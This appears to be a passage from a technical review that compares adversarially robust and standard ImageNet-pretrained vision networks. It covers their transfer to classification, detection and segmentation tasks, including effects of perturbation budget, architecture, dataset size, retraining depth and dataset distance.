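With fixed features, the x4 network is the best robust network on every dataset. Its best budget is 0.05 or less on all ten non-CIFAR datasets except Caltech-101, where it is 0.25. The reported advantage on ordinary photographs therefore comes largely from the networks involved in the anomaly.

Much of the robust networks' advantage depends on the x4 networks. On the ten datasets other than CIFAR, the best robust network leads the best standard one by an average of 2.6 points with all widths included, but by only 0.8 without x4. Standard networks then do better on SUN397 (by 0.75 points) and Flowers (by 0.64), and the robust lead drops from about 3.5 points to 0.15 on Food and from 2.3 to 0.56 on Caltech-256. The robust lead stays above one point only on Aircraft, Cars and Caltech-101. Part of the remaining 0.8-point average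 lead may also be luck, because the best robust network is still picked from 27 candidates and the best standard one from only three.

The CIFAR results depend much less on the doubtful baseline, the standard x4 network. Without x4, the best robust network still leads by 13.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 20.5 on CIFAR-100. Among the x4 networks, comparing ε = 3 with ε = 0.01 avoids that baseline, and the larger budget still adds 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.2 on CIFAR-100. These gains are much smaller than the leads over the standard x4 network (15.7 and 23.4 points), but they show that a substantial perturbation budget improves fixed features for small, enlarged images.

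Someone choosing among these downloadable networks does not need to know what caused the jump. For sharp photographs and frozen features, an x4 network with a budget between 0.01 and 0.05 is a better choice than the standard x4 network on nearly every dataset, if the extra computation is acceptable. But it would be a mistake to use several times the usual computation on adversarial pretraining in the hope of the same gain, since a better standard recipe might provide it with less computation.

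### Six other architectures at a budget of 3

Salman and colleagues fully retrained six other convolutional architectures, which tests whether the pattern at ε = 3 extends beyond ResNets. Three are fairly large (DenseNet-161, ResNeXt50 and VGG16), and three are designed to use little computation (MobileNet-v2, ShuffleNet and MNASNet). In the table, R² is the share of the variance in transfer accuracy that ImageNet accuracy explains. The last two columns show the robust version's lead over the standard version for the architectures with the highest and lowest ImageNet accuracy.

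| Target dataset | R², standard | R², robust | Architectures where robust did better | DenseNet-161, in points | MNASNet, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 6 of 6 | +0.83 | +0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 6 of 6 | +2.12 | +0.11 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1 of 6 | −0.94 | −7.76 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0 of 6 | −1.87 | −4.86 |
| Cars | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0 of 6 | −0.37 | −5.78 |
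| Flowers | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0 of 6 | −2.16 | −45.08 |
| Pets | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0 of 6 | −2.70 | −17.79 |

Salman and colleagues say the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy is higher for the robust networks. That is clearly true only on the two CIFAR datasets. The difference on Caltech-256 is just 0.01, and on the other four datasets the correlation is lower for the robust networks.

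Compared directly with the standard version, the robust version did better in all 12 comparisons on the CIFAR datasets but in only one of the other 30, MobileNet-v2 on Caltech-101, by 0.11 points. The pattern for ResNet-50 at ε = 3, where a large budget helps on small, enlarged images and hurts on sharp photographs, therefore extends to quite different convolutional designs. Salman and colleagues did not train these six architectures with small budgets, so the results don't show whether the gains of the x4 network at ε = 0.01 would recur.

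Networks that lose more ImageNet accuracy in adversarial training also tend to lose more on the target task. DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt50 each lose about 11 points on ImageNet and less than three on Pets, while ShuffleNet loses 21 and almost eight. The ResNets show the same pattern with fixed features. ResNet-18 loses 16.7 points on ImageNet and 13.3 on Pets, while the x4 network loses 8.2 and 5.1. VGG16 has by far the most weights of the six networks but loses 17 points on ImageNet, so the number of weights is not the only factor.

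Some of the losses in the compact networks may come from unsuitable training settings. Salman and colleagues used the same ImageNet training settings for every architecture, and their standard MobileNet-v2 was 10.5 points less accurate than their ResNet-50, about twice the gap that Kornblith and colleagues found. Even without adversarial training, MNASNet scored only 72.06% on Flowers, while the other five standard networks scored above 95%. Its 45-point loss there probably reflects a failed adaptation to the dataset rather than a weakness of robust features.

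### Transformers, newer convolutional networks and larger datasets

Many current vision models differ from these networks in architecture, training objective and data, and any of these differences could alter the effect of robust pretraining. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from all of them. ConvNeXt networks are convolutional but borrow several design choices from transformers. Other models learn from unlabelled images or from billions of captioned ones.

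Vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks usually normalise each image separately, so they have no batch statistics like those that Salman and colleagues left unfrozen in their ResNets. If the changing statistics caused the standard ResNets' low scores with fixed features, robust models should have a smaller advantage over standard ones in these newer architectures when features are fixed.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* includes robust ConvNeXt networks, though it retrains all its backbones for robustness. It ranks each combination of backbone and training loss by a score combining several measures, including ordinary accuracy. After five passes of full retraining, a small robust ConvNeXt ranked first, a robust ResNet-50 second and the same ConvNeXt with a different loss third.

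Robust pretraining had no clear advantage among the largest backbones in that ranking. A standard vision transformer came sixth overall with a score of 1,502, and a ConvNeXt pretrained on about two billion captioned images came seventh with 1,499. A robust ConvNeXt of the same size, pretrained only on ImageNet, came eighth with 1,474. Robust pretraining should help most when the final model must itself be robust, so these close scores give little reason to expect a large benefit in ordinary accuracy. But the models also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of robust pretraining.

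*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) includes three self-supervised networks that come closer to the right procedure, because they were pretrained on attacked images and then trained on ordinary ones. The pretraining tasks needed no labels. Accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images was 79% for the network that learned to fill in missing patches, 87% for the one that learned to recognise how far an image had been rotated, and 80% for the one that learned to put shuffled pieces in order. This eight-point spread suggests that the choice of pretraining task matters a good deal. However, both training stages used CIFAR-10, so the results do not show transfer to a new dataset. They also do not show the effect of adversarial training, because the comparison lacks networks that learned the same tasks without attacks.

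*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* gives a controlled theoretical comparison of adversarial and standard pretraining for transformers with a simplified form of attention. These transformers learn new tasks from labelled examples in their input, without changing their weights. Each task is to separate two or more classes whose inputs come from normal distributions. With enough layers, adversarially pretrained transformers can approach the lowest possible error under attack, even on tasks from this family that were absent from pretraining. Standard pretraining cannot achieve this, however many tasks and examples it includes.

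In this model, robust pretraining can lose ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data, which counts against the idea that it only needs more data to match standard pretraining. But the model leaves out what might make robust features useful in vision. Its new tasks come from the same family as the pretraining tasks, whereas an ImageNet network may have to classify aircraft or house numbers.

Evidence on much larger image collections is equally indirect. Deng and colleagues varied the amount of source data, but only up to the full ImageNet, which is less than a thousandth the size of a two-billion-image collection. Yamada and Otani tested a vision transformer, Swin, but mainly to see whether its resistance to corrupted images carries over to other tasks.

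None of these studies pretrains the same transformer, ConvNeXt or self-supervised network with and without adversarial training and then compares ordinary accuracy on new image classification tasks. This comparison would be especially informative for methods that aim to raise both ordinary accuracy and robustness, such as AdvProp, which normalises ordinary and attacked images separately, and Pyramid Adversarial Training, which perturbs images at several scales. If such a method made a network more robust and more accurate on ImageNet, it would improve both properties that Salman and colleagues consider helpful, so researchers would also need a standard network of equal ImageNet accuracy to attribute any gain in transfer to robustness.

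## How target data, distance from ImageNet and retraining change the result

Salman and colleagues adapted their networks to the whole training set of each target task. The best evidence for smaller datasets, such as a few hundred labelled images, comes from Utrera and colleagues, who varied both the amount of target data and how much of the network they retrained.

They adapted their standard ResNet-50 and three robust ones to six datasets, using the full training sets and random subsets that doubled in size from 100 to 25,600 images. Each subset had at least one image per class. They retrained the last layer plus zero, one, three or nine blocks. By their count this produced 14,400 adapted networks, although the random seeds they list would give about 12,600.

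### From 100 images to the full training set

The table shows how far the robust model with an ℓ2 budget of 3 led the standard one, in percentage points, with three blocks retrained.

| Target images | SVHN | KMNIST | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +14.40 | +17.47 | +15.14 | +5.69 | +3.40 | +0.57 |
| 400 | +24.67 | +19.20 | +6.19 | +3.29 | +4.81 | +3.17 |
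| 1,600 | +15.70 | +10.89 | +2.66 | +2.19 | +4.02 | +7.76 |
| 6,400 | +7.83 | +6.91 | +1.39 | +1.10 | +3.63 | +3.84 |
| 25,600 | +2.12 | +0.51 | +0.21 | −0.18 | +0.99 | +0.60 |
| All | +0.69 | +0.28 | +0.23 | +0.21 | +0.50 | +0.75 |

With 400 SVHN training images, the robust model classified 61.97% of the test images correctly and the standard model 37.30%. With all 73,257, the scores were 96.02% and 95.33%. On CIFAR-10, the gap with the full training set was half a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, the robust model's lead was largest at 1,600 images rather than at 100, because 100 images provide only one per class and both models scored below 9% with so few.

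Robust pretraining can considerably reduce the number of labelled images needed for a new task. The robust model did about as well with 400 SVHN images as the standard one did with 1,600 (62.14%), and about as well with 3,200 CIFAR-10 images as the standard one did with 6,400.

Part of the decline in the robust model's lead is a ceiling effect, since two models that both score above 95% must be within 5 points of each other. But the advantage also shrinks when measured in odds. Robust pretraining multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 with 400 SVHN images and by only 1.2 with the full set.

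Utrera and colleagues say the robust model is ahead on all six datasets, but with 25,600 Fashion-MNIST training images the standard model scored 93.42% and the robust one 93.24%. The other two robust models were also behind. The gap averages 18 of 10,000 test images over five runs, so it is closer to a tie than a loss. The small leads on the full datasets call for the same caution.

All six datasets consist of small images that were enlarged, and such images favour robust models anyway. Scarce data alone does not seem to be enough to give robust models an advantage. Flowers and Pets contain sharp photographs and have only 2,040 and 3,680 training images, but Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 did worse than the standard one on both. Neither group varied the number of training images for sharp photographs.

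### Faster learning in early epochs

The robust model also learned faster. With 3,200 target images, it was ahead on all six datasets after both 11 and 21 of the 150 epochs. Utrera and colleagues report the same pattern with 800 and 12,800 images. SVHN and KMNIST benefited most. This could save time for someone who has to stop training early.

The result on speed overlaps with the one on small datasets, because networks adapted to small subsets also received fewer weight updates. With 128 images per update, 100 epochs on 400 images take about 400 updates, while 150 epochs on all of SVHN take almost 86,000. Some of the standard model's deficit at 400 images may therefore reflect unfinished training. Varying the number of images with the number of updates fixed would separate the effect of dataset size from that of training length. All the models also used the same starting learning rate of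 0.1, which is ten times the larger of the two rates that Salman and colleagues tried and may have suited the robust weights better.

### Training from random weights

For some tasks, skipping pretraining works better. Utrera and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on the target data alone. The last two columns show the smallest training set at which these networks outperformed each pretrained model.

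| Target dataset | Random weights, all data | Standard, all data | Robust, all data | Overtook standard at | Overtook robust at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.53% | 95.33% | 96.02% | 6,400 | 25,600 |
| KMNIST | 99.01% | 98.07% | 98.35% | 3,200 | 25,600 |
| MNIST | 99.68% | 99.19% | 99.42% | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.42% | 78.49% | 79.24% | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.08% | 95.36% | 95.86% | – | – |
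| Fashion-MNIST | 93.97% | 94.51% | 94.72% | – | – |

Once there were a few thousand training images of digits or characters, the standard ImageNet model did worse than a model trained from random initialization. The robust model beat the standard one at 6,400 SVHN images, but the standard model was by then a weak baseline.

The networks with random weights had an advantage in this comparison because they could change every layer, while the pretrained ones kept all but three blocks frozen. The results are therefore stronger evidence against freezing ImageNet features than against starting from them. When Terzi and colleagues retrained every layer on SVHN, their standard model reached 96.47% and their robust one 96.89%, close to the 96.53% from random weights. The random networks were at a disadvantage on the small subsets, where they had too few updates to learn much. With 3,200 SVHN images,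 they scored 22.94% after about 3,750 updates.

Kornblith and colleagues counted the training steps a network needed to reach 90% of its best odds of a correct answer. Averaged over their datasets, networks needed 1,151 steps from ImageNet weights and 19,531 from random ones. Given enough steps, networks that started from random weights matched the pretrained ones on Aircraft with only 1,600 images, or 16 per class. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), a study of networks that locate objects, similarly found that pretraining mainly speeds up learning, and that it reduces overfitting only when the target dataset is very small.

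These findings make the shrinking gap between robust and standard models less surprising. If a network can reach about the same accuracy from random weights, the choice between two sets of pretrained weights cannot matter much.

### How many blocks to retrain

Utrera and colleagues got the best results from retraining one or three blocks. Retraining zero or nine blocks gave worse results on all six datasets, for both standard and robust models.

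Retraining zero blocks leaves the last layer with features learned for ImageNet, but digits need different ones. Retraining nine of the network's sixteen blocks adjusts about 22 million of its 23.5 million convolutional weights. A few hundred images cannot determine that many weights, and large updates may overwrite useful general filters. The last three blocks hold about 15 million weights, but they come late in the network, where features are more specific to ImageNet's classes. The two CIFAR datasets did better with one retrained block than with three, which Utrera and colleagues attribute to the datasets' similarity to ImageNet.

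This explanation works for small subsets, but on a full dataset, retraining more of the network should help, and in other studies it does. With every layer retrained on CIFAR-100, Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 reached 87.26% and Terzi and colleagues' reached 87.31%, about eight points more than the 79.24% that Utrera and colleagues got from retraining three blocks. The high learning rate is a plausible reason why retraining nine blocks did badly in their experiments. Their finding is therefore weak evidence for freezing most of a network when target data is plentiful.

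The evidence on very small datasets is also mixed. Kornblith and colleagues found that with 47 to 800 images in total, a carefully fitted logistic regression on frozen features did at least as well as full retraining.

### Why the gain shrinks when more of the network can change

Terzi and colleagues adapted the same ImageNet models in three ways. They retrained either the last layer and the normalisation layer before it, the last layer and every normalisation layer, or the whole network. The table shows the robust model's lead, in points, for each method.

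| Target dataset | Last layer | Plus all normalisation layers | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | +26.44 | +0.94 | +0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | +13.46 | +3.88 | +1.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | +9.06 | +2.57 | +0.89 |
| MNIST | +4.12 | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +3.71 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Flowers | −2.32 | −1.59 | −0.37 |
| Aircraft | −2.91 | +0.06 | −4.17 |
| Cars | −9.65 | −6.38 | −1.87 |
| Indoor scenes | −9.78 | −3.51 | −4.78 |
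| Birds | −17.67 | +4.95 | −12.79 |
| Dogs | −22.14 | −12.77 | −7.12 |

Full retraining lets a robust model recover lost detail and a standard model build features it lacked, so the gap between them shrinks whichever was ahead. Yamada and Otani add that full retraining can also erase the robust features, which would remove any advantage they gave.

The more surprising result is in the middle column, where the normalisation layers were retrained with every convolutional filter frozen. This raised the standard model from 50.46% to 91.30% on SVHN and removed nearly all of the robust model's 26-point lead, although normalisation layers only rescale and shift each channel and together have about 53,000 adjustable numbers. The standard filters evidently carried most of the information needed to read house numbers, but the signals reached the last layer badly scaled. This makes it more likely that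 normalisation also accounts for some of the large fixed-feature leads on CIFAR, but doesn't prove it, because rescaling early channels also changes which features the later layers compute.

Unusually, retraining lowered accuracy on Birds and Dogs. On Birds, retraining the normalisation layers cut the standard model's accuracy from 53.58% to 24.04% and the robust model's from 35.91% to 28.98%, so the robust model's lead there comes from comparing two poor runs. On Dogs, the standard model's accuracy fell from 88.39% with frozen features to 83.34% after full retraining. The Dogs images come from ImageNet, so retraining on 12,000 of them could hardly improve on features learned from 1.2 million.

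The losses that remain in the last column may also be overstated. On Aircraft, Terzi and colleagues' fully retrained networks scored 67.15% (robust) and 71.32% (standard), a gap of 4.17 points. With the same architecture and budget, Salman and colleagues reached 83.66% and 85.62%, a gap of 1.96 points.

### Measuring the distance between two datasets

Terzi and colleagues propose that the advantage of robust features grows with the distance between the source and target tasks. Features fitted closely to the source task help when the target is similar, but for more distant targets, the researchers expect a robust network to benefit from having kept information that the source task did not need.

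To rank datasets by distance, they used a measure from Cui, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning*. A separate network turns every image into features, and the average over a class gives that class one point in feature space. The earth mover's distance is then the least work needed to move the source classes onto the target classes:

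$$d(S,T)=\frac{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,\lVert g(s_i)-g(t_j)\rVert}{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}}$$

Here g(sᵢ) and g(tⱼ) are the average features of source class i and target class j, and fᵢⱼ is the share of images that moves from one to the other in the arrangement with the smallest average distance. Suppose the features were single numbers, with source classes "dog" at 0 and "car" at 10, target classes "cat" at 1 and "truck" at 12, and equally many images in each. Dogs would move 1 to reach cats and cars would move 2 to reach trucks, so the distance between the datasets is the average, 1.5. The opposite pairing would average 10.5.

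Cui and colleagues designed the measure to choose source data for standard networks, and it worked for that purpose. To show why similarity matters, they compared pretraining on ImageNet with pretraining on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. iNaturalist pretraining did better on a bird dataset and worse on Dogs, because iNaturalist has more bird classes and ImageNet has more dog classes.

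The clearest support for the rule comes from networks that Terzi and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10 and adapted by retraining only the last layers:

| Target dataset | Standard | Robust, ε = 1 | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC (ImageNet part) | 84% | 80% | −4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.76% | 44.92% | +9.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 67.15% | 76.89% | +9.7 |
| SVHN | 36.67% | 58.34% | +21.7 |
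| MNIST | 64.17% | 88.11% | +23.9 |

CINIC has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Terzi and colleagues used only its ImageNet pictures, so the target images were new to the network but showed familiar classes, and standard features transferred better. The advantage of robust features then grows as the target images look less like CIFAR-10. The source and target images are all about the same small size, so blur from enlargement cannot explain this trend.

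The robust network led by 9.2 points when transferring from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 but trailed by 5.7 in the other direction. Distance alone cannot explain this reversal, because the earth mover's distance is the same in both directions when the feature extractor is fixed. Terzi and colleagues point out that CIFAR-100 covers more of what is needed for CIFAR-10 than the reverse. How much of the target task the source classes cover may therefore matter as much as distance.

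### What counts as close to ImageNet

Studies of networks pretrained on ImageNet disagree about which target datasets are close to it. Utrera and colleagues call the CIFAR datasets close and SVHN and KMNIST the most distant. Terzi and colleagues count CIFAR among the tasks that differ a lot from ImageNet, and birds, cars and dogs among the similar ones. If CIFAR is close, their rule predicts little benefit from robust features, yet Salman and colleagues found by far their largest fixed-feature gains on CIFAR.

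*Leveraging Normalization Layer in Adapters With Progressive Learning and Adaptive Distillation* (2023) used the earth mover's distance to rank 12 datasets by similarity to ImageNet. CIFAR-100 was the closest and CIFAR-10 the third closest, ahead of Aircraft and Birds, while MNIST and Flowers were near the bottom. By this ranking, the robust ImageNet model of Terzi and colleagues gained most on the closest targets and lost on one of the farthest, the opposite of their rule. But the ranking depends on the network that supplies the features, so it does not settle whether the rule holds. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) notes that the network Cui and colleagues used is not publicly available, and suggests using the source model itself instead.

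A dataset can be close to ImageNet in subject or in resolution. CIFAR-10, for example, has pictures of dogs, as ImageNet does, but at a lower resolution. Utrera and colleagues compared CIFAR only with other sets of small images, and its subjects are the closest of these to ImageNet's. The other ten datasets in Salman and colleagues' collection contain sharp photographs, so CIFAR stands out for its small images.

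When resolution is similar, the benefit of robust pretraining depends on what the images show. With 400 images in Utrera and colleagues' experiment, robust pretraining multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 to 2.7 on the digits and characters, but only by 1.2 to 1.3 on both CIFAR datasets and Fashion-MNIST, which show kinds of objects and clothing that ImageNet also contains.

Six of Salman and colleagues' datasets allow a similar check on sharp photographs, since all six require fine distinctions. According to Kornblith and colleagues, ImageNet covers the classes in Pets, Birdsnap and Food well, with most of the cat and dog breeds, 59 classes of birds and about 45 of fruit, vegetables and dishes. It covers Cars, Aircraft and Flowers less well. With fixed features, the robust ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 trailed the standard one by an average of 8.7 points on the three well-covered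 datasets and 2.3 points on the other three, as the distance rule predicts.

When Salman and colleagues shrank the images to 32×32 pixels and enlarged them again, the robust network led by an average of 11.5 points on the first three datasets and 11.8 on the others. Reducing the resolution shifted the comparison by 14 to 20 points in its favor, and how well ImageNet covers the classes no longer made a difference. For frozen ImageNet features, resolution therefore seems to matter more than subject, which explains why CIFAR gains so much even though its content is close to ImageNet's.

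A distance computed from features can mix differences in subject with differences in sharpness, because blurring a photograph changes its features without changing its subject. A better test of the rule would use the same network to measure the distance on sharp and shrunken copies of the same datasets, and check whether it predicts the robust model's lead on both.

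## Object detection and segmentation

An image classifier assigns one label to each picture. An object detector must also draw a box around each object, and a segmentation model must label every pixel. Both tasks require finding the edges of objects, so robust models may do badly at them if they respond weakly to fine detail. But most detection and segmentation systems start from an ImageNet classifier, so even a small improvement in pretraining would benefit many of them.

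### From a classifier to a detector

Engineers build a detector by taking a pretrained classifier such as ResNet-50, removing its last layer and keeping the rest as the backbone. A classifier averages its final grid of features over the whole image, but a detector keeps the grid because each position corresponds to a region of the image. Detectors usually also take finer grids from earlier blocks, which help with small objects, and many designs use a feature pyramid network (FPN) to merge these grids.

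New layers called heads then make the predictions. In Faster R-CNN, one head proposes regions that might contain an object, and another classifies each region and corrects its box. Mask R-CNN adds a head that marks the pixels of each object, which is called instance segmentation. RetinaNet predicts classes and boxes directly, without proposals. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class but does not separate objects of the same class. UperNet is a common design for this task.

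Training usually adjusts most of the backbone along with the randomly initialised heads, so detection and segmentation are close to full-network transfer. However, *FROD* (Awais, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) points out that most detectors freeze the backbone's normalisation layers. The changing batch statistics that may have weakened the standard models in Salman and colleagues' fixed-feature tests should therefore matter less here.

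### Average precision and mean intersection-over-union

Both measures are based on intersection-over-union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. For example, if the true box is 10 units wide and 10 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 2 units too far to the right, they share 80 square units and cover 120 in total. The IoU is therefore 0.67.

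Average precision (AP) measures how well a detector's boxes match the true objects of one class. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a true object reaches a threshold. One goes through the boxes from most to least confident and computes, after each box, the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of true objects found so far). AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, and the reported score is the average over all classes, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

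PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 classes, traditionally uses a threshold of 0.5, and the result is called AP50. COCO, which has 80 classes, averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The shifted box above passes only four of them, so precise boxes score higher on COCO's measure.

For semantic segmentation, each class s has its own IoU, which comes from pixel counts over the whole test set:

$$\text{IoU}_s=\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s}$$

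Here TP is the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN the number it misses. If a class has 100 pixels and the model finds 80 of them but also assigns 20 pixels from other classes to it, the IoU is 80/120, or 67%. The mean over classes (mIoU) gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

### Small gains for the best robust backbones

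Salman and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on VOC and COCO and Mask R-CNN on COCO, varying only the initial weights of the ResNet-50 backbone. They used the default settings of Detectron2, a detection library. For VOC, they compared one standard backbone with twelve robust ones. Because COCO takes longer to train on, they first tried every perturbation budget with a short training schedule. They then trained the standard backbone and the three robust backbones with the highest box AP on a schedule three times as long, averaging four runs.

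The scores appear in Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, a blog post about the same research:

| Task | Measure | Standard | Robust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC detection | Box AP | 52.80 | 53.87 | +1.07 |
| COCO detection | Box AP | 39.61 | 40.13 | +0.52 |
| COCO instance segmentation | Box AP | 40.74 | 41.04 | +0.30 |
| COCO instance segmentation | Mask AP | 36.98 | 37.23 | +0.25 |

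The post does not list the budgets used for these scores. Its classification results differ slightly from those in the paper, so the detection scores may come from an earlier round of experiments.

Robust backbones did better on all four measures, but their results again came from the best of several candidates. With twelve candidates and a standard deviation of 0.2 points, chance alone would put the best one about 0.33 points ahead on average. Chance could not easily explain the lead on VOC, but it could explain the two leads in instance segmentation, which are no larger than that.

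The standard baseline was also a little weak. Detectron2's settings suit the original release of ResNet-50, which differs slightly from the version Salman and colleagues used, and others had already noticed that their version does worse in this library. On COCO detection, the original standard backbone scores 0.07 points higher than the best robust one. If the post's figures are from the same experiment, the original scores about 40.20, 0.59 points above the standard backbone that Salman and colleagues used. Switching between the two standard networks therefore changed the score slightly more than adversarial training did. On the other tasks, the best robust backbones also beat the original standard backbone. A fairer test would adversarially train the original version of the network.

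### A loss on the same dataset

Awais and colleagues report the opposite result on VOC. They replaced the standard ResNet-50 backbone in a RetinaNet detector with a robust ResNet-50, kept the other settings the same and trained on ordinary images. AP50 fell from 64.8 to 59.6. Salman and colleagues used a different detector and a stricter IoU threshold, and they reported the best of twelve robust backbones, whereas Awais and colleagues tested only one.

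The size of this loss is doubtful. In Awais and colleagues' main comparison, a standard RetinaNet scores 75.2 on the same dataset, more than ten points above the standard score in the swap. Their own version of the robust detector, which retrains at most one of the backbone's four large blocks, scores 64.1 with frozen normalisation. It is odd that this is higher than the 59.6 scored by the detector with three retrained blocks, because in another of their experiments ordinary precision rose with the number of retrained blocks.

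Letting the batch statistics adapt to the new dataset raised the robust detector to 67.1. This is the paper's best score for a robust RetinaNet without adversarial training on VOC, but it is still 8.1 points below the standard detector. Under a ten-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the robust detector keeps an AP50 of about 20, compared with 1.2 for the standard one. Simply swapping the backbone gave almost no protection, with an attacked AP50 of 0.39 for the robust backbone and 0.01 for the standard one.

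### Larger budgets do worse on ordinary images

Yamada and Otani retrained four robust models, with ℓ2 budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, for detection on COCO and semantic segmentation on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with 150 classes and 20,210 training images. The models did worse on unaltered images as the budget grew.

The decline at larger budgets and the gains in the Microsoft post could both hold if AP rises slightly at very small budgets and then falls, as accuracy did for some sharp photographs in the classification experiments. The four models include no standard network, so we cannot tell from their trend whether any robust backbone beats a standard one. The decline is harder to reconcile with Salman and colleagues' broader statement that robust backbones *generally* gave higher AP. Yamada and Otani used a different library, MMDetection, and chose the learning rate for their ResNets from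 three candidates, while Salman and colleagues kept the defaults. Either difference could shift the best budget. For an ordinary detector, a backbone with a budget of 0.1 or less is a better first choice than one with a budget of 3.

### Noise, blur and bad weather

Yamada and Otani were mainly interested in common image corruptions, which nobody chooses to fool a network. They applied 15 kinds to the test images, in four groups: noise, blur, weather effects such as snow, and digital distortions. Their main measure is the share of performance that a model loses:

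$$\text{drop}=1-\frac{\tfrac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}P_c}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

P_c is the model's score under corruption c, and P_clean is its score on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the model with a budget of 0.1 scored highest of the four on unaltered images and had the smallest drop under corruption. After retraining for detection or segmentation, the same model had the largest drop. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help corruption robustness transfer, and they contrast this with earlier findings that it helps classification.

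The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the earlier studies measured accuracy on unaltered images. The conclusion also goes further than the trend supports. Resistance to corruption on ImageNet clearly did not predict resistance on the new tasks, but the models with larger budgets lost a smaller share of their performance when images in those tasks were corrupted. This looks like a modest benefit of adversarial training, though these models also scored lower on unaltered images.

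A detector can have a smaller relative drop under corruption and still score lower on corrupted images. In another experiment, they retrained a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained with PRIME, a method that corrupts training images, for COCO detection with and without PRIME. Using PRIME in retraining reduced the drop from 22.3% to 21.2%, but it also reduced box AP from 36.42 to 31.47 on ordinary images and from 28.30 to 24.80 on corrupted ones. On ADE20K, PRIME improved both scores, from 40.64 to 40.91 mIoU on ordinary images and from 28.56 to 30.56 on corrupted ones. With PRIME-pretrained backbones, low learning rates preserved more of the relative robustness but left the detector less precise.

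Architecture made more difference than robust pretraining in their tests. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with two others trained on altered ImageNet images, one with ANT and one with DeepAugment and AugMix. They also tested Swin-T, a vision transformer of similar size without special robustness training. The table gives the drop, in percent, with the backbone frozen.

| Backbone | COCO: noise | COCO: blur | COCO: digital | COCO: weather | ADE20K: noise | ADE20K: blur | ADE20K: digital | ADE20K: weather |
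|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 44.0 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 49.0 | 29.4 | 17.0 | 25.7 |
| ResNet-50, ANT | 21.9 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 17.8 | 23.4 | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 16.4 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 19.1 |
| Swin-T | 18.0 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 |

With frozen backbones, the combined augmentation did best on most kinds of corruption in COCO, while Swin-T did best on noise and weather in ADE20K. After full retraining, Swin-T had the smallest average drop on both tasks. Yamada and Otani suggest that robustness from the architecture, unlike robust features, survives retraining. Their evidence is limited to one transformer family and one ResNet, and the two models used different settings for detection and segmentation. Swin-T's advantage also did not extend to CIFAR-10, where the standard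 ResNet-50 had the smallest drop after full retraining. Yamada and Otani left adversarially trained Swin models for future work.

### When the detector itself must resist attacks

Most later work with robust backbones instead tests which backbone is the better starting point when the detector or segmentation model is also adversarially trained. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) does this for three COCO detectors with ResNet-50 backbones. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) does it for semantic segmentation with newer architectures. The first three rows below give AP, and the rest give mIoU. Every attack has an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, but the detection and segmentation rows use different attacks.

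| Model and dataset | Ordinary images: standard backbone | Ordinary images: robust backbone | Attacked: standard backbone | Attacked: robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 24.4 | 29.9 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| FCOS, COCO | 22.6 | 30.5 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| DN-DETR, COCO | 28.4 | 31.8 | 11.0 | 16.8 |
| UperNet with ConvNeXt-T, VOC | 73.1 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 64.9 |
| UperNet with ConvNeXt-S, VOC | 74.6 | 76.6 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
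| UperNet with ConvNeXt-T, ADE20K | 26.1 | 31.7 | 12.8 | 17.2 |
| Segmenter with ViT-S, ADE20K | 26.8 | 28.7 | 11.1 | 14.9 |

The robust backbone did better in every row, on both ordinary and attacked images. But training without attacks still gives higher scores on ordinary images, at 40.5 to 41.9 AP for the three COCO detectors and 77.2 mIoU for UperNet with ConvNeXt-T on VOC. Robust pretraining reduces the accuracy a detector loses on ordinary images when it is trained adversarially, but this does not mean it would improve a detector that never needs to resist attacks.

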